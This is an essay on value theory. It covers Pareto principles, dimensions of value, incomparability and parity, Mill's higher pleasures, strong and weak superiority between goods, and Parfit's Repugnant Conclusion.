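Chang also suggests that, beyond some threshold, having more of a particular talent can make someone a worse philosopher. This example doesn't depend on balance, and it would threaten Weak Pareto as well. If a philosopher were at the threshold for originality, clarity and every other relevant quality, increasing them all would produce a worse philosopher who is better in every relevant way, which is hard to make sense of.

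Hedden and Muñoz suggest that when there is an ideal amount of some quality, the real dimension of value is closeness to that ideal. A latte gets better as its ratio of milk to coffee approaches the right one, so adding milk improves it only up to a point.

Another kind of counterexample involves very small improvements. Cristian Constantinescu doubts that adding two mildly insightful lines to a David Lodge novel would make it a better novel. But if the lines make the novel more insightful, it is unclear why they can't also make it very slightly better. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that two essays can both deserve a B even if one is slightly better in every relevant respect, and concludes that they are equally good. But a teacher who uses only a few grades has chosen to ignore small differences that still exist between the essays.

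### Does the reply make the principle empty?

If we can answer every counterexample to Strong Pareto by finding another dimension, the principle may seem safe only because it has no content. Suppose someone thinks a life with 60 units of pleasure is worse than an otherwise identical life with 50, but can't explain why. We could protect the principle by inventing a dimension called "not having exactly 60 units of pleasure".

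Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, to which overall value is responsive. This definition is meant to exclude invented dimensions such as having exactly 60 units of pleasure, which is not a way of being bad. It also excludes some more natural candidates, such as duration. Larry Temkin describes experiences by their intensity and duration, so that a slight pleasure lasting 100 hours is (1, 100) and an intense pain of the same length is (−100, 100). Duration is not a dimension of value because the same length counts in favour of the pleasure and against the pain.

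The last part of the definition makes Strong Pareto almost true by definition, and Hedden and Muñoz accept that the definition and the principle support each other. The principle by itself therefore excludes no ranking of outcomes, much as Brown argued about additivity. But it constrains the reasons people can give for their rankings. Anyone who thinks the more pleasant life is worse has to name a respect in which it is worse, and we can then ask whether that is a way of being bad. Lacking balance is a much more plausible way of being bad than not having exactly 60 units. The definition gives little help in less clear cases, and Hedden and Muñoz admit that it is fuzzy.

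They also propose Dimensionalism, the thesis that the overall value of things depends only on which dimensions are relevant and how good the things are on each. Strong Pareto requires overall value to depend on the dimensions, and Dimensionalism adds that it depends on nothing else. A Dimensionalist who agrees with Ross that the universe in which the virtuous are happy is better must therefore count the match between virtue and happiness as a dimension, because the other universe has the same amounts of both.

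One possible problem is that context can make a dimension irrelevant. If you promise a friend that you won't let a small price difference decide which coat you choose, the more expensive coat may become the better choice, although neither coat has changed. Hedden and Muñoz answer that price is no longer a relevant dimension.

Michael Morreau raises a harder case, without endorsing it. Simplicity may matter more in physics than in ecology, so a theory's goodness would depend on its subject as well as its simplicity and fit with the data. The subject can't be another dimension, since being about physics doesn't make a theory better. Hedden and Muñoz hope that deeper dimensions will explain why simplicity matters more in some fields than in others. They don't identify any, and they recommend Dimensionalism only as a working hypothesis.

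### Three rules for combining scores

When each outcome is better than the other in some way, we need a rule for trading one dimension against another. The table compares three rules that give pleasure and knowledge equal weight. Hedden and Muñoz use the scores of A and B to illustrate the square-root rule. C and the product rule are further illustrations.

| Outcome | Pleasure | Knowledge | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product |
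|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 49 | 49 | 98 | 14 | 2,401 |
| C | 121 | 16 | 137 | 15 | 1,936 |

From best to worst, the sum gives C, A, B; the square roots give C, B, A; and the product gives B, C, A. The rules differ only in where they place B. All three put C above A, as Weak Pareto requires, because C is better on both dimensions.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight before adding. With twice the weight on knowledge, B would outrank A by 147 to 100. The rule assumes a constant rate of exchange, so an extra unit of knowledge always makes up for the same loss of pleasure, however much of each there already is. It needs comparable units but no true zero, because adding 100 to every knowledge score raises every total by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. An interval scale is therefore enough, such as Celsius, where differences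 are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary.

The square-root rule gives each further unit of a good less weight than the one before, so it favours outcomes with a mixture of goods. But more of a good always raises the total. The life that scored (50, 50) gets about 14.1 and the one that scored (100, 50) gets about 17.1, so the rule can't support Chang's judgment that the extra pleasure makes a life worse.

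Hedden and Muñoz note that the rule assumes a ratio scale for each dimension, comparisons between dimensions and no negative scores. It needs the first two because changing the scale for one dimension can reverse the ranking. If we add 100 to every knowledge score, A becomes (100, 100) and B becomes (49, 149), so the square roots add up to 20 for A and about 19.2 for B. If we keep the original zero but measure knowledge in units 49 times as large, B becomes (49, 1) and its total falls to 8, below A's 10.

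The product rule also needs a true zero, because adding 100 to the knowledge scores gives A 10,000 and B only 7,301. But it doesn't need a rate of exchange between units, because doubling every knowledge score doubles every product and doesn't change the ranking. This is an advantage if nobody can say how much pleasure a unit of knowledge is worth.

The product rule has problems too. Any outcome that lacks one good scores zero, so 200 units of pleasure without knowledge rank no higher than 100 without it. The rule therefore violates Strong Pareto, though it satisfies Weak Pareto as long as no score is negative. With negative scores it gives absurd results, because an outcome with −10 on both dimensions scores 100 and ranks above an outcome with 9 on both, which scores 81.

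The choice between these rules depends partly on our views about value. Someone who thinks that no amount of pleasure could make up for total ignorance has a reason to prefer the product to the sum. But the choice also depends on what we can measure, and we probably don't have a scale for knowledge with a true zero and equal units. Lexical ranking avoids this problem because it needs only an order on each dimension. It compares outcomes on the most important dimension first and uses the others only to break ties.

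### The small-improvement argument

Each of these rules gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Many comparisons don't seem to work like that. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equally good.

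Philosophers use "incommensurable" in different ways. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, distinguishes incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, from incomparability. She argues that only incomparability threatens rational choice, because we can choose the better of two options without knowing how much better it is. But Raz uses the two words interchangeably, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's term "hard case" is useful for pairs that seem to fit that description, because it leaves open why they seem to.

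The main argument that some pairs really are like this is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with careers in law and philosophy:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical one.
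4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

The argument is valid, and the second and fourth steps are hard to deny. Critics usually ask how we can know that the first and third are true. One career may be slightly better, and we may be unable to tell which.

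Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first, but still no better than the coffee. Since the question is only which drink tastes better to this person, it is strange to suggest that one tastes better and the person can't tell. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of one drink may fade before we taste the other, so Chang replaced the drinks with two dresses that we can see side by side.

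This reply is persuasive about taste, but we have no such authority over which of two careers or two societies is better. Chang therefore adds an argument that doesn't depend on our judgment of any particular pair. She holds the philosophical career fixed and varies the lawyer's salary. The legal career is better if the salary is high enough and worse if it is low enough. If one dollar can never make the difference between its being worse and its being better, then at some salary in between it is neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents more would make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse, and one dollar would make the difference.

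Chang admits that this looks like the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but if we keep taking grains, there is eventually no heap left. Chang denies that the argument rests on the same mistake.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz concluded that the lawyer's and clarinettist's careers are incomparable. He held that two options are incomparable if neither is better and we can improve one without making it better than the other. This follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways things can compare.

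Chang thinks there is a fourth way for two things to be comparable, which is being on a par. Mozart and Michelangelo are a hard case with respect to creativity, but Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Suppose there is a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the last in one respect. Chang claims that in cases like this, so small a change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither artist is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must stand in a fourth relation.

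The weak point is the claim about small changes. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that "comparable" is vague and that Chang's argument illicitly relies on this vagueness. *Parity and Comparability* raises the objection that the claim may assume what Chang needs to prove. Someone who believes in incomparability already thinks that a long enough series of small changes can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so they have little reason to grant that no single step could do it.

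Padoan (2026), in *On the Possibility of Parity*, represents parity by keeping the scores on each dimension separate instead of combining them. Mozart and Michelangelo are then on a par in creativity because each scores higher on some dimensions and neither scores higher on all. This explains why a small improvement in one artist doesn't settle the comparison. But conflicting scores aren't enough for parity. Talentlessi, an imagined artist with little talent, might have slightly more feeling for marble than Mozart did, and Mozart would still be far more creative. The model therefore also needs an account of when an advantage on one dimension is too small to count against advantages on the others.

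John Broome explains hard cases more conservatively, as cases of vagueness. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz, *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he asks us to compare a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The colours near the red end are redder than the orange and those near the purple end are not, but for some in the middle it is unclear, because "redder than" is vague. We could make the phrase precise in several ways, which philosophers call sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

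"Better than" may be vague in the same way. On some ways of making it precise, the legal career is better than the philosophical one, and on others it is worse, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse. We may then accept the first step of the small-improvement argument because we confuse "not definitely better" with "definitely not better". *The small improvement argument* (2008) similarly objects that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

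Broome once thought he could show that vagueness leaves no room for any other explanation. He relied on the principle that, for any two things X and Y, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y isn't better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample in his own taste in holidays. He prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. Broome's principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome now concedes that the principle is not always true.

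Chang's main objection to explaining hard comparisons by vagueness is that we can settle a vague question by decree. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and nothing is left to find out. But if we decide to call a career in banking better than one in interior design, how they compare is still an open question. A defender of vagueness could say that questions about value always stay open. Chang replies that vagueness would then not explain why such cases are hard. Her reply goes too far, because vagueness might explain why none of the three relations (better, worse or equally good) definitely holds, even if it does not explain why a decree leaves us dissatisfied.

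### Hard cases within a single dimension

The exact wording of Strong Pareto matters in hard cases. The principle requires A to be at least as good as B on the other dimensions. This is a stronger requirement than being no worse, because in a hard case A can be no worse than B without being at least as good.

Hedden and Muñoz use an example from Caspar Hare to show a problem with the weaker wording. Suppose the welfare of three people is all that matters. Each could be a philosopher, a slightly better-off philosopher or a journalist. The journalist's life is not better than, worse than or equally as good as either philosopher's.

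| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Journalist | Better-off philosopher | Philosopher |
| Second person | Philosopher | Journalist | Better-off philosopher |
| Third person | Better-off philosopher | Philosopher | Journalist |

A is better than B for the third person, B is better than C for the first, and C is better than A for the second. In each pair, the outcome named first is no worse for anyone else. The weaker wording therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Strong Pareto avoids this circle because no outcome in the table is at least as good as another for everyone.

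Hedden and Muñoz conclude that a hard case on one dimension can count against the claim that either outcome is better overall, even if it gives no reason to choose the other outcome.

### What a chooser may do

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if it is not worse than any alternative. Suppose a pear is better than an orange, and it is hard to say how an apple compares with either. If the apple is incomparable or on a par with each of them, none of the fruits is optimal, but the apple and the pear are both maximal. The economist Amartya Sen held that a rational choice need only be maximal, so on his view we may choose either the apple or the pear.

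The three explanations of hard cases support different advice. Raz thought that when two options are incomparable, choosing either is justified, because there are good reasons for both. Chang thinks that in such cases nothing can justify choosing one over the other. If the options are on a par, she thinks we may either commit to one, which gives us a new reason to choose it, or drift, choosing one for the reasons we already had. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, she argues that parity has practical consequences that neither incomparability nor the usual three relations can explain. Wlodek Rabinowicz instead defines parity by which preferences are permissible. Broome thinks that when it is vague which option is better, choosing either is at best borderline permissible.

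The disagreement matters most when one choice follows another. Broome discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime between staying in France with his mother and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. Suppose that on Monday he can stay or take a fairly safe route to Britain, and he chooses to stay. On Tuesday the safe route has closed, and he takes a more dangerous one. If both choices were hard cases, neither seems wrong. But together they put him on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one, which was definitely better.

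If staying was incomparable with both routes, or on a par with them, each of his choices was permissible, and Broome can find nothing that he clearly did wrong. If the comparisons were vague instead, then on every sharpening either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route, so he chose the worse option on one of the two days. He definitely did something wrong, although it may be indefinite which choice was the mistake. Broome considers this the right result and counts it in favour of vagueness.

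Chang thinks this result is wrong. Chang holds that people can rationally give up one career for another, change their minds and return on slightly worse terms, without having made any mistake. Broome also allows that the student may reasonably change his mind on Tuesday, since his earlier decision to stay does not oblige him to keep staying. But Broome insists that if the student then leaves, he made a mistake on one of the two days.

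Chang seems right that we would not usually call the student irrational, especially if he had no idea on Monday that the safe route would close. He is harder to defend if he knew everything in advance. He could then compare whole plans, and a plan that ends with the dangerous route is worse than one that ends with the safe route, whatever we think about staying.

Someone who repeatedly trades in hard cases can also lose money. Andersson and Herlitz describe a person who chooses the apple over the pear, trades the apple for the orange, and then pays a little to trade the orange for the pear. The person could have had the pear for nothing at the start. Making a plan and sticking to it would prevent this, but it is not obvious why someone should do so when a permissible alternative comes up. Looking ahead would also prevent it, though it can mean refusing options that are maximal when we consider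 each choice separately.

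## Higher and lower goods

If the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the goods in it, enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. Many philosophers have thought that some goods are exceptions. Francis Hutcheson, in a book he finished in 1738, held that even a short exercise of virtue is worth incomparably more than the most lasting sensual pleasure. John Stuart Mill later made a similar claim about two kinds of pleasure.

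### Mill's competent judges

Critics called utilitarianism a doctrine fit only for pigs, because it makes pleasure and freedom from pain the only things desirable as ends. Earlier utilitarians had answered that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones. Mill agreed in *Utilitarianism*, but thought that a utilitarian could also call some pleasures better in quality, regardless of their amount.

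Mill's test for comparing two pleasures is to ask people who know both well. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. If they would choose it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of", it is superior in quality. Mill was sure that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied with life.

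Mill defended the test by pointing out that we have no better way to compare amounts. To find out which of two pains is sharper, we must rely on people who have felt both. This is a good reply to someone who trusts such people about intensity but not about quality. But nobody has experienced an unlimited quantity of any pleasure, so judges who say that no quantity would be enough go well beyond their own experience.

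People who know both kinds of pleasure also often choose the lower one. Mill thought that some do so out of weakness, taking the nearer good even though they know it is worth less. Others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he compared to a tender plant that dies when work and company don't sustain it. No doubt this happens, but if we assume that everyone who gives up poetry can no longer enjoy it, and disqualify them as judges, the agreement of the remaining judges is no evidence that poetry is better. We need evidence other than people's preferences to tell who can still enjoy poetry.

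### What Mill meant by quality

Scholars disagree about how much better a higher pleasure has to be. Dale Miller thinks the first part of Mill's test is enough: a pleasure is higher if judges prefer it to an equal amount of another. On this reading, a large amount of the lower pleasure could be worth more than a little of the higher. Jonathan Riley thinks the second part is also necessary, and takes Mill to mean that the smallest amount of a higher pleasure is better than any finite amount of a lower one.

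Elizabeth Anderson's example of books and dessert makes Riley's interpretation look too extreme. Instead of a life with a great deal of reading and no dessert, many people would prefer one with slightly less reading and plenty of dessert. But if reading is a higher pleasure, Riley's interpretation implies that no amount of dessert could make up for the lost reading.

Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, replies that Mill was mainly ranking whole ways of living. Mill compares a human being with a pig and an intelligent person with a fool. An intelligent person's life can include both reading and dessert, so someone who puts down a book to eat cake has not chosen a lower way of living. This interpretation fits Mill's examples well and makes his claim much easier to believe.

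Beaumont also observes that the quantity of pleasure a judge's "nature is capable of" is at most a lifetime's worth. Mill's test may therefore imply only that a human life with a little mental pleasure is better than the life of one contented pig, not that it is better than any number of such lives. Other evidence favours the more extreme reading. In an 1854 diary entry Mill wrote, without any limit on quantity, that less of a higher kind of happiness is preferable to more of a lower. In 1865 he told a friend that reading Plato in Avignon was "infinitely pleasanter" than listening to speeches in the House of Commons, but he was probably exaggerating.

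### Whether Mill was still a hedonist

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* notes that Mill considered his position hedonistic. Sidgwick, Moore and others disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains Sidgwick's objection that a hedonist can call one pleasure better than another only if it is more pleasurable, which seems to be a difference in quantity. Nicholas Sturgeon has replied on Mill's behalf that how great a pleasure is may depend on its quality as well as its intensity and duration.

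Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish how pleasurable experiences are from how good they are. If an evening of poetry is more pleasurable than any number of evenings of bingo, Mill can prefer the poetry and still say that more pleasure is always better. But if enough bingo would be more pleasurable than the poetry and still not as good, he has to give up that principle.

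The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green raised a more serious problem. Mill explains the judges' preference by their sense of dignity, which makes them unwilling to sink into a lower kind of life. If they prefer philosophy because it is more dignified, they seem to think it has value apart from the pleasure it gives. Their preference is then evidence that philosophy is better rather than what makes it better. According to the encyclopedia, Mill is most consistent if we read him as a perfectionist, who thinks happiness consists in exercising our higher capacities.

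Mill could answer with his own claim that the sense of dignity is part of the judges' happiness. But Nozick's experience machine could make a fool feel exactly like Socrates. If the judges would still rather be Socrates than that fool, the feeling of dignity can't be what they care about. Green seems to be right about Mill's explanation, but this is no objection to higher goods themselves, since a pluralist can accept them without claiming that they are all pleasures.

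### Virtue, trumping and discontinuity

In 1930 Ross ranked any virtue above any pleasure, because he thought that virtue begins at a point on the scale of value higher than pleasure ever reaches. Skelton examines one of his arguments. Ross observed that we often feel a duty to become morally better but rarely, if ever, feel a duty to get pleasure for ourselves, and he inferred that no gain in pleasure can make up for a loss of virtue. But earlier in the same book he had decided that we do have a duty to get pleasure for ourselves, since our own pleasure is good. Even if we had no such duty, it would not follow that virtue is infinitely better.

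The claim is hardest to accept when a little virtue is weighed against a great deal of pain, which Ross treated in the same way as a loss of pleasure. Suppose we could cure a painful disease that affects millions of people, but only if one person briefly became slightly less generous. Skelton thinks that preventing enough pain more than makes up for a small loss of virtue, and it is hard to disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 1939 Ross no longer put the two on one scale, but that doesn't make it easier to accept that the disease should go uncured.

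James Griffin distinguished "trumping", where any amount of one good, however small, outranks any amount of another, from "discontinuity", where enough of one good outranks any amount of another. Ross's claim about virtue is an example of trumping. Discontinuity would allow us to trade a little virtue for the cure, even if a great deal of virtue were better than any amount of pleasure.

Griffin thought that fifty years at a very high level of well-being, with close relationships, understanding and the chance to accomplish something, may be better than any number of years with barely more pleasure than pain. Derek Parfit similarly compared a century of ecstasy with an eternal life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. He thought the century would be better, even though every day of the eternal life would be worth living.

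Griffin doubted that a whole category such as liberty outranks another such as prosperity, because instances of each vary so much in importance. In an appendix to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Millian Superiorities* (2005), John Broome and Rabinowicz suggest that one way to understand this is to compare changes from a particular starting point. If someone is starving, any improvement in their food may be better than any change in their entertainment, but if they have plenty to eat, the reverse may be true.

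### Strong and weak superiority

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define Griffin's two relations precisely, for objects of any kind, such as experiences, years or lives. They call objects "copies" if the objects are alike in every respect that matters to value. They assume that the ranking is transitive and complete, that any number of copies can form a whole, and that adding another copy always makes such a whole better.

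- **Archimedean property:** for any object A and any object B with positive value, some number of Bs is at least as good as A.
- **Strong superiority:** A is strongly superior to B if and only if one A is better than any number of Bs.
- **Weak superiority:** A is weakly superior to B if and only if some number of As is better than any number of Bs.

The Archimedean property is named after a property of positive numbers: if we add a small number to itself often enough, the sum eventually exceeds any larger number. Many ordinary goods seem to have the Archimedean property. If you would rather spend a week in Stockholm than a week in Copenhagen, you might still prefer a longer holiday in Copenhagen to the week in Stockholm.

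Strong superiority implies weak superiority, because the number of As that weak superiority requires can be one. Both violate the Archimedean property. If ten As are better than any number of Bs, the whole made of those ten As is a single object that no number of Bs can match.

Whether one good is strongly or only weakly superior to another can depend on what we count as one unit of it. Ten minutes of music may not be better than every quantity of dessert, although a lifetime of music is. Music is then only weakly superior to dessert if we count it in ten-minute pieces, but strongly superior if we count it in lifetimes. This matters for Mill, because it is more plausible that a whole way of living outranks any quantity of a lower pleasure than that a few minutes of reading does.

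### Superiority without infinite value

Riley and Jesper Ryberg, among others, have assumed that a strongly superior good must be infinitely better than the good it outranks. If a concert is worth 5, a crossword is worth 2 and values add up, three crosswords are worth 6, more than the concert. Enough crosswords will always be worth more than the concert unless its value is infinite. But if one concert had infinite value, it would be hard to see how two could be better.

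We can avoid infinite values by ranking outcomes lexically, first by virtue and then by pleasure only to break ties. If we write the amount of virtue before the amount of pleasure, (1, 0) ranks above (0, 1,000,000), and (2, 0) ranks above both. As Knutsson (2016) points out, we can still add such pairs by summing the amounts of virtue and pleasure separately.

Another way is to give up additivity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe three objects worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further copy of an object adds half as much as the one before. We can call them a concert, a film and a crossword. The totals are as follows.

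| | One | Two | Three | Limit, never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Films | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Crosswords | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One concert is better than any number of crosswords, because crosswords never add up to more than 4. The concert is therefore strongly superior to the crossword, though it is worth only two and a half times as much as one crossword. But the concert is not strongly superior to the film, since three films are worth 5.25, which is more than one concert. Nor is the film strongly superior to the crossword, since three crosswords are worth 3.5, which is more than one film. So one good can be strongly superior to another even when there is a third good between them and neither step down involves strong superiority.

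The numbers are deliberately artificial. The value of each crossword declines, as the pleasure of each doughnut did in the earlier case, but here the decline occurs even if the person enjoys the hundredth crossword as much as the first.

Riley argues that this is impossible for a hedonist who thinks that pleasures differ only in intensity and duration, because on such a theory each unit of pleasure contributes as much value as any other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the units contribute equally only within a given whole. If ten equal units of pleasure are worth 5 together, we can credit each with 0.5, but that doesn't tell us how much an eleventh would add. Their reply shows that the position is consistent, but a hedonist who adopts it still has to explain why the eleventh unit should add less when it feels exactly like the first.

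Karsten Klint Jensen has shown that limits like these are hard to avoid. Suppose that five concerts are better than any number of crosswords and we can represent the ranking by ordinary numbers. The total for crosswords rises with each one added but can never pass the number for five concerts, so it must have an upper limit.

Such a limit does not show that the later crosswords matter less. In the lexical ranking of virtue and pleasure, suppose that each outcome contains a whole number of units of both, v of virtue and p of pleasure. The formula v + p/(p + 1) then puts every outcome in the right order. Without any virtue, successive units of pleasure give 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, never reaching 1. The increases get smaller because an endless series of outcomes has to fit below 1. The formula represents only the order, and someone who ranks outcomes this way may think that every unit of pleasure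 is equally good.

### What happens in a sequence

Suppose each object in a sequence is a little worse than the one before, and the first outranks any number of the last. Ryberg thought that some object in the sequence must then outrank any number of the next. The concert, the film and the crossword show that this is not always true. Whether it is true depends on a condition called Independence. Under this condition, A is at least as good as B if and only if replacing B with A in any whole gives a whole that is at least as good. Additivity implies Independence, but lexical ranking satisfies it too.

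If Independence holds, Ryberg is right. In the example, three films are at least as good as a concert, and two crosswords are exactly as good as a film. If Independence held, replacing each film with two crosswords wouldn't make the whole worse, so six crosswords would be at least as good as the concert. Likewise, in a longer sequence, if enough copies of each object can match the one before it, enough copies of the last can match the first. The first object can therefore be strongly superior to the last only if some object in the sequence is strongly superior to the next. But six crosswords are worth only about 3.94, less than the concert, so Independence must be false in the example.

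Independence also removes the difference between weak and strong superiority, as Klint Jensen proved. Suppose that an hour of music is not strongly superior to a dessert, because ten desserts are at least as good as the music. Independence implies that twenty desserts are at least as good as two hours of music, thirty at least as good as three hours, and so on for any number of hours. Music is therefore not even weakly superior to dessert.

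This is a problem for Griffin's claim that discontinuity can hold even if the lower good never loses its value. If every good makes the same contribution whatever else is present, Independence holds, and some amount of the higher good can outrank every amount of the lower only if a single unit does. Griffin could reply that a day or a year is the wrong unit, because a life's accomplishments may depend on how its years fit together, so fifty good years may contain something that no single year does. But then the contribution of each year depends on the others.

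Anyone who accepts weak superiority without strong superiority can also construct a sequence like the one Ryberg ruled out. Suppose that fifty excellent years are better than any number of drab ones, but that enough drab years are better than one excellent year. The sequence starts with a life of fifty excellent years, followed by one of forty-nine, and so on down to one excellent year and finally one drab year. The first life is strongly superior to the last. But no life is strongly superior to the next, because enough repetitions of a slightly shorter excellent life contain more excellent years than the longer one, and enough drab years are better than a single excellent one.

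By contrast, if the first object in a sequence is weakly superior to the last, some object must be weakly superior to the next, whether or not Independence holds. Take the sequence of concerts, films and crosswords, and suppose that two concerts are better than any number of crosswords. If concerts are weakly superior to films, the claim holds. If they are not, some number of films is at least as good as the two concerts. By transitivity, those films are better than any number of crosswords, so films are weakly superior to crosswords. For a longer sequence, we repeat the argument until we find such a pair. In the table, weak superiority holds at both steps, since two concerts are better than any number of films and two films are better than any number of crosswords.

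Broome and Rabinowicz proved a similar result for features of outcomes, such as nourishment and entertainment, when we compare changes from a fixed starting point. The result can fail if we require one feature to be weakly superior from every starting point. Ross meant his claim about virtue to hold generally, so this difference matters for views like his.

### Deny superiority or accept it between similar goods

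Pleasures can be arranged in a series from ecstasy to the faint pleasure of hearing muzak, each very slightly less intense than the one before. If ecstasy is even weakly superior to muzak, then somewhere in the series a certain number of pleasures must be better than any number of slightly less intense ones. We must either accept this or deny that ecstasy is superior to muzak. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz wrote in 2005 that they could not agree which option to prefer. Knutsson reports that Arrhenius finds weak superiority between neighbours in the series implausible, while it does not worry Rabinowicz.

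The case for denying superiority is strongest when the goods differ only in degree. If two pleasures are almost equally intense, it seems that many more of the weaker ones should make up for the difference. Alastair Norcross and others have also argued that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, so we should put little trust in the judgment that no amount of muzak would be enough. Parfit replied that we can understand the claim that no number would be enough even if we can't imagine the numbers. He is right, but understanding the claim doesn't give us a reason to believe it.

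The best defence of accepting superiority is that one good can be weakly superior to another without being much better. Suppose that one pleasure is worth 1 and a slightly weaker one is worth 0.99, and each further copy of either adds half as much as the one before. The totals approach 2 and 1.98. Seven of the stronger pleasures are worth about 1.984, so they are better than any number of the weaker ones. Yet any given number of the stronger pleasures is worth at most 0.02 more than the same number of the weaker ones.

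This answers the charge that weak superiority between similar goods is absurd, but only by assuming that value has a limit. After seven of the weaker pleasures, a million more would add less than 0.02 in total. That may be acceptable for hearing the same song again, but it is much less plausible for relief from pain, since someone's thousandth headache is as unpleasant as the first.

Erik Carlson defends superiority with an argument that doesn't depend on repeating one good. He thinks a life with very high welfare needs most of the goods on a list that includes friendship, knowledge and freedom. We can always improve a life that has only pleasure by adding more pleasure, but we can't make it excellent that way. At some point we have to add a good of a new kind, and Carlson thinks this step can't be arbitrarily small. Assuming that every step in the sequence is slight would therefore beg the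 question against superiority.

Knutsson suggests answering Carlson by making the facts, rather than the values, change gradually. For example, a friendship can begin with a nod on the stairs and grow one conversation at a time. No single conversation seems to turn a life without friendship into a life with it, so the large step that Carlson needs is hard to find. Carlson could say that the boundary is vague, as Mozaffar Qizilbash seems to say about serious and minor illnesses. A serious illness may then be worse than any number of minor ones, even if no illness is clearly worse than any number of slightly milder ones.

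Vagueness would explain why we can't find the step, but it doesn't remove the step. If the ranking is complete and transitive on every way of making "better" precise, the result about weak superiority applies on each of them, though to different pairs. So it is definitely true that some good is weakly superior to its neighbour, but indefinite which one. Justin Klocksiem instead puts a definite threshold between mere discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and genuine pain, such as a broken bone. This gives a reason for the break, but the mildest pain and the worst discomfort may feel almost the same.

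Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that different options may suit different goods. Denying superiority seems right for pleasures that differ only in intensity. Accepting superiority is more attractive if welfare includes goods such as achievement and understanding, since enough small losses can remove one of these from a life entirely. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels avoid the choice by rejecting transitivity, which the proof relies on.

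### If some goods can't be ranked

The proof about weak superiority also relies on completeness, because it requires that if two concerts are not better than some number of films, those films are at least as good as the concerts. But the comparison may be a hard case, in which neither is better and they are not equally good. The proof then fails, and a sequence can have weak superiority between its ends without having it between any neighbours.

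Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define a weaker relation, calling A minimally superior to B if there is some number of As that no number of Bs is better than. They show that if the ranking is transitive and the first object in a sequence is minimally superior to the last, some object must still be minimally superior to the next. Suppose the sequence is concerts, films, crosswords, and no number of crosswords is better than two concerts. If concerts are not minimally superior to films, some number of films is better than two concerts. No number of crosswords can be better than those films, because it would then also be better than two concerts. So films are minimally superior to crosswords.

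Knutsson considers minimal superiority between neighbours easier to accept because it doesn't require the more intense pleasures to be better than every number of slightly weaker ones. The two may instead be hard to compare. This helps when the neighbours differ in several ways, as two careers or two friendships do, but much less when two pleasures are alike except for a slight difference in intensity. Even a billion times as many of the weaker pleasures would still not be better than some number of the stronger ones, and it is hard to see what would make such a simple comparison difficult.

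## Higher goods, large populations and risk

Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, on a scale where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Their welfare adds up to one trillion. In another outcome, two trillion people each have a welfare of 1. If more total welfare is always better, the second outcome is better, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

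Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. The general claim is that for any population of people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that Sidgwick had already seen that utilitarianism leads to this conclusion. They add that it is a problem for non-utilitarians too. The two populations may be alike in every respect that matters except welfare, so a pluralist who counts welfare as one good among several still has to rank them.

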